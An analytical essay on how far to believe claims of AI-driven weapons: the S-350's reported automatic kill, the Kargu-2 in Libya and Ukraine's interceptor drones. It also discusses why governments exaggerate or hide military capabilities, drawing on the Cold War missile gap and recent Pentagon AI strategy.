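The claim about Russia's S-350 air defense system began with an unnamed "well-informed source" quoted by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, on 24 May 2023. In *Why is Russia's S-350 Vityaz Air Defense System Better Than US-Made Patriot?* (2023), the source said the system had downed several Ukrainian warplanes and drones in fully automatic mode, a world first. Three weeks later, according to Sputnik's *Russian Missile System S-350 Destroys Real Target Automatically for First Time* (2023), the industry minister, Denis Manturov, said the S-350 had hit a target automatically, "using artificial intelligence without the participation of the human". But he credited this news to the Obukhov Plant, a Russian engineering company, so he was passing on a company's announcement.

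The next day, Sputnik's *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-in AI* (2023) said that its own report from May "corroborated" the minister. Corroboration requires a second source with independent knowledge of the facts, and the minister, the company and the anonymous source may all have been repeating the same account. Foreign outlets made the story sound even more certain. The headline of EurAsian Times' *1st Kill By 'Artificial Intelligence'!* said that Russia had confirmed the kill.

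The accounts also differ on what the system shot down. The anonymous source said it hit several warplanes and drones, while Manturov mentioned only "a target". Israel Noticias, a Spanish-language news site, reported that the Russian defence ministry had announced that an S-350 shot down one Ukrainian MiG-29 in the Donetsk region. The Russian outlet Vzglyad later quoted an unnamed source who said the system had done this without an operator. An S-350 may well have shot down a MiG-29, but the evidence that it did so automatically comes from an unnamed source.

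In Unmanned Airspace's *Russian surface-to-air missile 'destroys air targets using AI technology'*, the source said that "an operator just did not interfere in the running of the system" and so confirmed the machine's choice. EurAsian Times, citing the Russian agency RIA Novosti, adds that the crew only monitored the system. This description fits any automatic mode, including the one Patriot crews had in 1991.

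The source mentioned the S-350's "artificial intelligence elements" but did not explain how they worked. The only technical detail it gave was that the radar worked in active and passive modes at once, sending out pulses while also listening for other emitters. The source said this made the system harder to jam and better at classifying targets, but engineers can achieve both without a trained model.

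The simplest explanation is that the crew switched on a hard-coded automatic mode and let it run. The designers had good reason to include one. The War Zone's *Ukraine Appears To Have Destroyed Its First Russian S-350 Air Defense System* reports that the S-350 can track up to 40 targets and engage eight of them with two missiles each, which is a lot for a crew to approve one by one. Alternatively, a trained model may have helped to identify the aircraft while written rules decided when to fire, or it may have made the firing decision as well. An operator may also have approved the launch in the usual way, and somebody embellished the story afterwards.

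The S-350's claimed "world first" is wrong if it refers to automatic fire in combat. Patriot engaged Iraqi missiles in automatic mode in 1991, and a Patriot battery in that mode destroyed a US Navy F-18 in 2003. Since the Iraqi targets were missiles and the F-18 was friendly, the S-350 may still have been the first system to shoot down an enemy aircraft with no operator involved. Or it may have been the first air-defence system to do so with a trained model, but nobody outside Russia has been able to check that.

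### How far the S-350 claim should move an analyst

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps clarify the problem. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that a learned component makes the S-350's firing decision. The probability should be above zero because Bondar finds that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decision-making, but not very high, because air-defence systems have had hard-coded automatic modes for decades.

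The analyst then hears that the S-350 shot down an aircraft automatically, and believes it. If an automatic shootdown is equally likely with either kind of software, the probability stays at 20%.

Next, the analyst hears officials call the system "AI". Suppose they would use that label 90% of the time for a learned system and 60% of the time for a hard-coded one. Then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

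So the whole story should move the analyst from 20% to about 27%. Most of the disagreement between reasonable people will be about the 60%, since nobody has measured how freely Russian officials use the word. The result is sensitive to it:

| Chance that officials call a hard-coded system "AI" | Probability that a learned component makes the firing decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
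| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

Even specialists disagree about whether written rules count as AI, so it is hard to defend the assumption that officials use the term strictly. Manturov's statement is fairly strong evidence only under that assumption.

Analysts can also overestimate the probability by counting repeated claims as independent evidence. The label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An analyst who treated the anonymous source, the minister and Sputnik's follow-up article as three independent witnesses would multiply by 1.5 three times and get a probability of 46%. If all three go back to one person at the manufacturer, the probability should still be 27%.

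The calculation covers only the firing decision. The chance that the S-350 has a trained model anywhere in the system, for instance to help classify radar tracks, is at least as high and probably higher.

Vranic (2019) reported for the defence publisher Janes that in July 2019, before the war, Colonel Yuri Muravkin of Russia's surface-to-air missile troops called the S-350 a "cruise missile killer" and praised the number of missiles on each launcher. He mentioned artificial intelligence only as a feature of a different system, the Pantsir-SM. This might lower the starting figure, but only slightly, because engineers could have added new software to the S-350 in the four years that followed.

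A log of the engagement and a copy of the software would be much stronger evidence than any of these statements. The log would show whether an operator authorised the launch, and the software would show whether the system contained a trained model. Both are probably in the S-350's command post, which is a separate vehicle from its launchers. The losses The War Zone describes were launchers. One ran into a Russian minefield in February 2024 and its crew abandoned it, and a Ukrainian strike later destroyed another. Even an intact launcher might not contain the software that controls when to fire.

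Little information has come out since 2023, but the claim has changed from a story about one battle to a feature of an upgraded product. When Kyiv Post covered the destruction of the second launcher, it relayed a statement from Russian sources that the latest version, the S-350M, was "AI enhanced" and could therefore shoot down aircraft without an operator. The wording is nearly the same as the anonymous source's in 2023.

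### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case is older, and its original source had less obvious reason to boast. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) published a report on breaches of the arms embargo. It also describes the 2020 fighting in which the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

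This wording leaves several points open. The "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted drones may have carried out the attacks. "Remotely engaged" suggests that an operator was involved. A weapon that doesn't *require* a data link may still have had one. The panel did not write that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone or chosen a target by itself.

The panel had little need to specify which mode the drone was in. Its job was to establish which states had sent weapons to Libya, so it needed to show that the drone was there. The passage refers readers to an annex containing an infographic about the Kargu-2. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions the remains of a Kargu-2 found in the country. The wreckage shows that someone used the drone, but not whether an operator was in control, since the model can fly either way.

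Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Journalists usually placed it in March 2020, probably because the panel begins its account with a government offensive launched on 27 March. But the panel's table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2. The drone could have arrived before the panel noticed it, so the two dates are compatible, and the attack could have happened at any point in a period of at least two months.

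The press took up the story at the end of May 2021, after two writers on drones, Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling, drew attention to the passage, according to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Some outlets were careful. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) hedged in its headline. A report carried by the American radio station WRVO (2021) said that such a weapon had "made its wartime debut", but noted that the panel had not explicitly said it killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the incident, if confirmed, would probably be the first known case of a weapon based on machine learning being used to kill. Overt Defense's *The Turkish Kargu-2 Carries Out The First Autonomous Drone Attack* (2021) reported without qualification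 that the drone had found live targets with AI and destroyed them "without the need for any commands".

*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the Red Cross's website, reprints an article from The Verge that tries to correct the more excited coverage but makes a mistake of its own. The article states that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's report, that phrase follows a mention of the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system that Haftar's side was using. It seems to mean that many Pantsirs were destroyed, so it is not evidence of how many people the drones hit.

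The Turkish side denied the story in different ways. Özgür Güleryüz, who runs STM, said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack, and that the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart, according to EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, said the armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), military sources confirmed that the Kargu-2 had seen action in Libya several times, but said it flew autonomously only to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike.

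These denials are plausible as accounts of what happened in Libya, but they are harder to reconcile with STM's own description of what the drone can do. Al-Monitor notes that the Kargu-2 had an autonomous mode that users could program to attack without a data link, and that STM advertised the drone's machine-learning algorithms. The panel's phrase about data connectivity closely resembles this product description, so the panel may have been describing the drone's specification rather than anything a witness saw.

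Kallenborn and Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, read the passage differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. McDonald thought the drone could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was", and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same forces. Their views are closer than these remarks suggest. In an interview for George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn also said that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously. He told The Verge that this is hard to determine because a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

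McDonald's doubts seem better supported. The panel's text is evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and STM's advertising is evidence that it contained a trained model, but neither is evidence of which mode its operators chose. The drone's memory, the ground control unit or the crew's orders might have contained a record of the mode, but if any such record survives, nobody has published it.

As with the S-350, it is doubtful that an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 would have been a first. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours, search for air-defence radar signals and dive at a radar without human approval. The panel's table lists a Harpy in Libya, identified seven weeks before the Kargu-2. Kallenborn has a good reason for treating the two differently. A Harpy won't mistake a child walking down the street for a target, because the child doesn't emit radar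 signals, but a trained image-recognition model might. A learned system choosing human targets would be new, but that is the least certain part of the account.

STM has since made stronger claims about the Kargu's autonomy. In 2021, Güleryüz said of autonomous attack that "we are not there yet". In 2026, STM quoted him describing the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by a swarm of 20 Kargus in a Turkish live-fire exercise, which he called a world first. This is decent evidence that the drone can now attack by itself, at least on a range where the organisers have set out the targets, but it doesn't show what an earlier version did in Libya six years before. STM's use of "fully autonomous" also calls for caution, because a 2025 press release about a Kargu that homes in on radio signals used the term for the weapon and, a few lines later, described it striking a target "under operator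 control".

### Ukraine's "AI-driven air defence"

Ukraine's use of trained models is easier to establish, and the confusion is about how much the models do. Shortly after Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister, the columnist David Ignatius visited him in Kyiv and wrote in the Washington Post that Ukraine would soon deploy interceptors "powered by artificial intelligence". Ignatius expected the "foundation" for autonomous missile defences covering all of Ukraine to be ready within six months.

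Defence Matters, a European news site, compared the column with what Ukrainian agencies had announced and found the announcements more modest. Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, had used Palantir software to set up a "Dataroom", a secure computing environment where Ukrainian companies can train and test models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets recorded in the war. The first aim was to help small interceptor drones recognise and hit Shaheds, which are slow and fly fairly predictable routes. Defence Matters found nothing in the official descriptions that would stop ballistic or hypersonic missiles, and no mention of the six-month deadline.

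Ignatius's word "foundation" is defensible, since a collection of labelled images is a foundation of sorts, but a reader could easily picture a missile shield that runs itself. The difference between a missile shield and better interceptor drones matters to Russian planners, who would respond to the shield by changing how they use ballistic missiles and to the drones by changing how they use Shaheds.

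In June 2026, Fedorov announced that one of the new interceptors had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) reported that the technology automates 95% of the interception, and ran under the headline "Ukrainian Drones Now Autonomously Down Shaheds". Fedorov gave a more exact description in InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026). The operator watches targets move on a screen, selects one and orders the strike with a click. The drone then launches and flies towards the target, and AI recognises the Shahed at close range and steers the drone into it.

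The 95% has no obvious unit and could be a share of the steps, the flight time or the work that an operator used to do. The remaining 5% includes choosing the target and ordering the attack, the parts that usually worry people about autonomous weapons. An observer who knew only the percentage would think the human had almost no role left.

Fedorov published a video of the interceptor destroying a Russian drone, which makes it likely that the interceptor works at least some of the time. No one has offered evidence this strong for the S-350's automatic kill or for the Kargu-2 in Libya. But a video of one success can't show how many attempts failed. Test results with the number of launches, hits and wrongly identified objects would be far more useful, though Ukraine has an obvious reason to keep them from Russia.

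Ukraine's air defences have since gained another probable learned component, the gun turrets around Kyiv that shot down jet-powered drones in October 2026. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), the air force reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi describes them as the last layer of a defence in which missiles, mobile guns and other systems engage the drones further out. Bagnet's *В Украине тестируют лазерные системы ПВО и создают ракеты с ИИ*, a Ukrainian report from July 2026, quotes Fedorov as saying that the country is also creating missiles with AI, so Ignatius may have been right to mention missiles. The phrase could mean anything from a better seeker to a weapon that picks its own targets.

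In June 2026, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in a 2024 test, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator and set to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and that the team concluded the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Nobody watched the drones choose those targets, so the only evidence is the developer's account and damage that other weapons could have caused. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the government has not confirmed the test, and that drones without a data link leave few operator logs or video feeds to check.

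Kokhanovskyy's account is more specific than the UN panel's because he says the drones acted alone. He also sells drones, and according to Small Wars Journal he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting. Two Small Wars Journal articles describe those rules differently. According to one, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is where Fedorov's interceptor uses it. The other describes a ban on *fully autonomous targeting* at that stage, which the interceptor would comply with because a person has already chosen the Shahed. An outsider who read only the first article might conclude that Ukraine was breaking its own policy.

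CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine had made real progress towards partial autonomy, but that humans were still important in the decision to engage and fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration. The report predates the 2026 systems.

### What "AI" referred to in each case

| | S-350 | Kargu-2 in Libya | Ukraine's interceptor drones |
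|---|---|---|---|
| What people called "AI" | Firing without an operator's intervention | The drone's advertised image recognition | Recognition and homing near the target |
| Did it contain a trained model? | Unknown | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Did it choose targets without a person? | Possibly, in automatic mode | Unknown | No, an operator picks the target |
| Evidence that would help most | Software and logs from the command post | The drone's memory or the crew's orders | Test results, including failures |

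The S-350 quite plausibly acted alone, but it is unclear whether it used anything learned. The Kargu-2 probably had a trained model, though whether it acted alone is in doubt. Both became "the first AI kill" in the press because readers took evidence of autonomy as evidence of learning, or the reverse. In Ukraine, officials accurately applied the AI label to one component, and the label then spread to the decision to attack and to missiles that may not exist yet.

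Some analysts define military AI too narrowly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* does not count drones with machine vision as "fully AI-enabled" because they still rely on people to distinguish targets. Fedorov's interceptor might not qualify by that standard, although its recogniser is very probably a trained model. The S-350 source's standard is loose enough to include a hard-coded gun from 1980. A government that collected both kinds of statement and counted mentions of "AI" would conclude that Russia had the more advanced system.

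Claims of a "first" are made just as loosely. Small Wars Journal wrote that Kokhanovskyy's test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. Newspapers had reported a first in Libya five years earlier, with a similar caveat.

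## Why governments exaggerate some capabilities and hide others

A government has several reasons to say that a missile battery is very good. Rivals may decide not to attack, the legislature may fund more batteries, and foreign buyers may place orders. But the government also has a reason to hide how the battery works, because rivals who find out can look for ways to beat it. The Russian officials who credited the S-350 with an automatic kill evidently thought the publicity was worth the risk.

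### When it pays to keep a weapon secret

Most weapons still work after a rival learns about them. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) study the exceptions, *clandestine capabilities*, which may stop working once the other side understands them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring then told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of that ability.

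A secret weapon can't deter anyone. A government could announce that it has one, but Green and Long expect rivals to disbelieve a claim made without evidence. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might also show rivals which weaknesses to fix.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long suggest that officials deciding whether to reveal a capability ask whether they could replace it if they lost it, and how easily the rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. It had no obvious substitute, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so secrecy was the obvious choice. In 1983, by contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications.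 The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. Green and Long argue that similar considerations apply in long peacetime rivalries, when states have more reason to signal than scholars had assumed.

A simple formula illustrates how the two conditions combine. A government should reveal a capability if

$$G > c\,(1-r)\,M$$

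where $G$ is the political gain from revealing it, $M$ is its military value while it is secret, $c$ is the probability that the rival will counter it, and $r$ is the share of its value that other capabilities could replace. If the rival has a 90% chance of countering a jamming method that has no substitute, revealing it costs 90% of its military value on average. If the rival has a 20% chance of countering an interception method, and other methods could replace three-quarters of its value, revealing it costs only 5%.

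A government can sometimes avoid the choice by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but allegedly fed them false technical information. In 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach and adds that crews may use a weapon badly if secrecy prevents them from practising with it under realistic conditions.

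### Why software makes bluffing easy

A minister can easily claim that a weapons battery uses "AI", but proving it would mean letting outsiders examine the software, which could help a rival defeat the system. A rival with a copy of a target-recognition model could test thousands of paint schemes and decoys against it until one worked. The owner could then retrain the model, but only after collecting enough pictures of the new disguises.

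Other military uses of AI are safer to reveal. For example, many states can use a language model to summarise intelligence reports, and a rival can do little to prevent it. Green and Long's reasoning implies that governments should talk freely about using AI in general but say very little about how a particular weapon recognises its targets.

Software also makes it easy to show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, since an outsider can't tell from a battery's behaviour whether it uses written rules or a trained model. This helps an honest owner protect a real model, but it also lets a bluffer give the same demonstration with hard-coded software and call it AI. Unless a spy or a captured battery exposes the bluff, the bluffer may never face any consequences.

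### The missile gap

The best-documented bluff of this kind concerned missiles. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, recounts that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact in a paper that June.

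In February 1960, the American intelligence agencies forecast how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have. The Air Force dissented from the later figures because it expected more launchers.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

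The joint forecast of the Soviet ICBM force for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times its real size. The analysts' main error was to assume that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely because they kept testing it. But the missile was cumbersome and could not stay fuelled for long, so the Soviets built a few launchers and waited for a better model.

Some of the evidence correctly suggested that the Soviet Union was not building a large missile force. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but by August it had seen only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. The Air Force answered that American intelligence was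 missing the evidence.

Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates of Soviet launchers came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. In an August 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. But even 50 was more than ten times too high, so competition for money can't explain the whole error. Everyone was also guessing because of Soviet secrecy.

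Two new sources settled whether the missile gap was real. American Corona satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the gap was a hoax. That September, the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' figure for long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Khrushchev had exaggerated this part of his missile force, but the rest was formidable, with an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

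By then the United States had reacted to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic attack programmes, according to Bird and Bird. They judge that the missile gap was in America's favour by 1961, and probably by 1959. John F. Kennedy, one of the politicians who had warned of the gap, said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

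The United States continued its build-up after learning the truth. In December 1962, more than a year after the revised estimate, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, privately advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", as Arms Control Wonk (2014) reports. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers and another 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). Khrushchev's boasts were only one cause of this build-up, but he seems to have gained little from them. He had given the West six months to accept his terms for a German peace treaty, but NATO stood firm and his campaign faded in the first half of 1959.

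### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several parts of this story could easily recur with AI. A state could show off one working prototype, and its rivals could assume that hundreds more were in service. Agencies that wanted money to respond would have a reason to believe this, and they could blame the lack of evidence on secrecy.

But satellites could settle the missile question because an ICBM needed a large, fixed launch site. In 1961, American analysts thought the Soviets would need about 18 months to prepare a site, even if they hurried. If a clear photograph showed only forest, there was no launcher there and wouldn't be one for some time. By contrast, a photograph of an air-defence battery shows nothing about its software, which a contractor can replace the next day.

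Inlow could also draw conclusions from the absence of half a million workers. But a few engineers with ordinary computers can train a model that recognises aircraft, so an analyst who finds no sign of a big effort learns little. Of the two sources that exposed Khrushchev, only the spy would help much against a similar bluff about AI. Khrushchev's claim lasted about two and a half years, while a false claim about a battery's software could last until somebody captured the battery.

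### The "AI peacocking" charge

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a six-page memorandum with a new AI strategy to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. He orders the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that can waive testing and contracting rules unless a law requires them.

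The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects". *Swarm Forge* pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, and *Agent Network* develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. *Project Grant* has the vaguer aim of turning deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum gives deadlines for the projects but no figures on how well any system works, and leaves some efforts to classified annexes. This fits Green and Long's reasoning fairly well, since Hegseth advertises the general effort but keeps particular capabilities secret.

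Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) calls the strategy an example of "AI peacocking", meaning loud public signalling about AI that makes others afraid of falling behind. The article overstates its case when it says the strategy presents AI as the only way to make the US military more lethal and efficient, which Hegseth never claims. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, think the intended audience is domestic, and call AI a "PR instrument" for winning public money.

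The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's AI strategy is more than "just another vision document". It says the Pentagon usually struggles to adopt technology, not to invent it, and that the strategy addresses this by forcing offices to share data and copy successful projects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* similarly describes pilot projects that had impressive results but never spread. Sankar, in *Last Supper Over*, praises the January reforms as a "giant leap in the right direction", but he is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

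The charge of peacocking fits the press release better than the memorandum. In the press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Department of War officials promise to make the United States the "world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". The memorandum is addressed to the Pentagon's leaders, and much of it is about the department's failings, such as hoarded data and slow approvals. A foreign analyst should give those complaints more weight than the boasts, because a government that only wanted to look strong would probably leave the complaints out.

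Later events support both sides. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. A rival who had dismissed American military AI as talk would have been badly wrong. But the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the seven projects and has made no statement about their status. In November, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) said that some early results "haven't lived up to the hype". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in December officials were still setting deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months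 earlier.

*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by researchers at the Pentagon's own Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes American leadership in AI as partly an "external signaling mechanism", so it isn't only critics who say the Pentagon is signalling to other countries. Speeches meant to impress Congress or reassure allies also reach Beijing and Moscow, where officials may take them more literally than the speaker intended.

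### Chinese and Russian displays

China and Russia also advertise their military AI. At a military exhibition in 2020, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, described robots with neural networks and "artificial intelligence elements", and said the technology was already a serious weapon. Chatham House, a British think tank, found in 2021 that apart from experimental prototypes, Russia's drones and ground robots still needed a remote operator. The Uran-9, a robot the size of a small tank, repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria in 2018 and had trouble firing on the move.

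A boast that exaggerates what a state has can still be a fair guide to what it is trying to build. Shoigu was wrong about 2020, but by 2026 investigators had good evidence of trained target recognition in some Russian drones. Similarly, in 1961 Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax but warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

China put "robotic wolves" in its September 2025 military parade in Beijing, which marked 80 years since the victory over Japan. The occasion suggests that the display was meant for Chinese citizens at least as much as for foreign attachés. A photograph of a walking robot doesn't show whether it chooses its own path or a soldier steers it. Holmes describes an earlier version of this problem. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because their missiles, which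 were better, were stored inside the hull. Chinese specialists have called their destroyers "China Aegis" after the American combat system, and Holmes doubts that outsiders can tell in peacetime whether the comparison is fair.

Officials may also want rivals to overreact. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken writes that a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money defending against something they only half understand. He thinks Chinese and Russian disclosures show that both countries take this into account. But the same display may be meant to please a president or sell robots abroad, and a foreign analyst can rarely tell which motive mattered most.

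China displays some of its robots in parades, but the procurement notices that American researchers used to study its military AI have gone offline. Analysts who rely on public material will therefore see more of what looks good on television and less of what the armed forces are buying.

### Why honest reassurance is hard to believe

Sometimes a government wants to look less dangerous than its rivals fear. Suppose the battery in the footage does run on rules from the 1980s, and its owner says so to calm a nervous neighbour. The neighbour can't rely on that statement, because a government hiding a trained model would say the same thing.

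Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 40% chance that the battery contains a trained model. If every government would deny it, whether or not it was true, the denial is worthless and the probability stays at 40%. Now suppose the neighbour asks to send engineers to look at the software, and that 60% of governments with nothing to hide would agree, compared with 10% of those hiding a model. If the owner agrees, the probability falls to

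$$\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.6} = 10\%$$

If the owner refuses, it rises to 60%. This counts unfairly against honest governments that refuse, as four in ten would in this example. They might have good reasons, because a rival could learn from even old rules how fast and how steeply to fly to avoid being shot at. Some would also be happy to let the neighbour keep overestimating them.

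Officials can be sincerely wrong about their own forces. Green and Long note that the United States splits its most secret programmes into compartments, and very few people have access to all of them. In classified war games, some capabilities appear only as what one participant called "magic pixie dust", which players have to trust without knowing what it is. A diplomat who denies that a weapon exists may not have clearance to know about it.

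Even with missiles, it was hard to prove that something didn't exist. Bird and Bird write that American intelligence had to show that the Soviets had not deployed ICBMs widely, which meant checking everywhere a launcher could be. In September 1961, the agencies thought they had good coverage of just over half of the most likely areas, and the Air Force still put the mid-1961 force at about 50 launchers. If Khrushchev had admitted that year to having only four, few American officials would have believed him.

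Public promises do little to help states judge each other's capabilities. After a summit on responsible military AI in February 2026, 39 states endorsed a document with specific recommendations on testing and other matters, but the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. According to Just Security, governments gave no official reasons for their decisions. A state might decline to endorse such a document because it has something to hide, or because it dislikes the wording.

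Even a reassurance that rivals believe may not change what they do. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said he thought the Soviets were probably not seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States had to plan for the worst plausible case anyway.

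## How public misconceptions of AI distort official judgement

Officials can misjudge a rival's missile battery even if nobody is trying to deceive them. They interpret the evidence using their own idea of what AI is, and most of them probably got that idea from chatbots, films and the news, as the public did.

### Five mistaken beliefs

Many people assume that any machine that acts alone must be using AI. Wood and colleagues complain that people now apply the term to almost any system that automates a complex task. An official who thinks this way will see a battery fire without an operator and credit its owner with trained models, along with the data and engineers to put them into other weapons. If the battery runs on rules from the 1980s, the official will also misjudge how it might fail, and planners will look for gaps in its training data instead of a badly set threshold.

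An AI weapon's model normally improves only when somebody retrains it and sends out an update, but some people imagine that all AI weapons learn as they fight. An official who believes this expects a battery fooled by a decoy to recognise that decoy the next day, and may reject a cheap countermeasure that would have worked for months. Updates can come quickly if units retrain their drones in the field, as Kronshtadt's system allows, so it is more useful to ask how often the rival updates its software.

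Others expect AI to have something like human judgement. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that people credit language models with deliberation and self-reflection, which could tempt leaders to defer to the models on whether to go to war. Erskine and Miller say the models have neither ability. Other researchers would dispute that, but a target recogniser is a simpler case. It assigns an image a category and a score, without assessing why a tank would be parked outside a school. An official who imagines a machine with an officer's judgement may expect a rival's weapon to hold fire when something looks odd, while one who imagines *The Terminator* may expect it to attack its owners. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, writes that the public's idea of military AI comes largely from Cold War science fiction films.

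A country's impressive chatbots are also poor evidence that its weapons are impressive. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, makes this point in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). He argues that a model like ChatGPT or Claude, trained on internet data, won't help anyone notice a Russian missile launch sooner, because that task needs specialised data. Lindsay's more general reason is that companies have plenty of data, stable laws and many chances to try again, whereas wars are rare and confusing. An official who judges by chatbots will tend to overrate the weapons of countries with famous AI companies and underrate those of a country like Russia. Chatbots are better evidence of a country's ability in intelligence analysis and planning, where armed forces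 do use general models.

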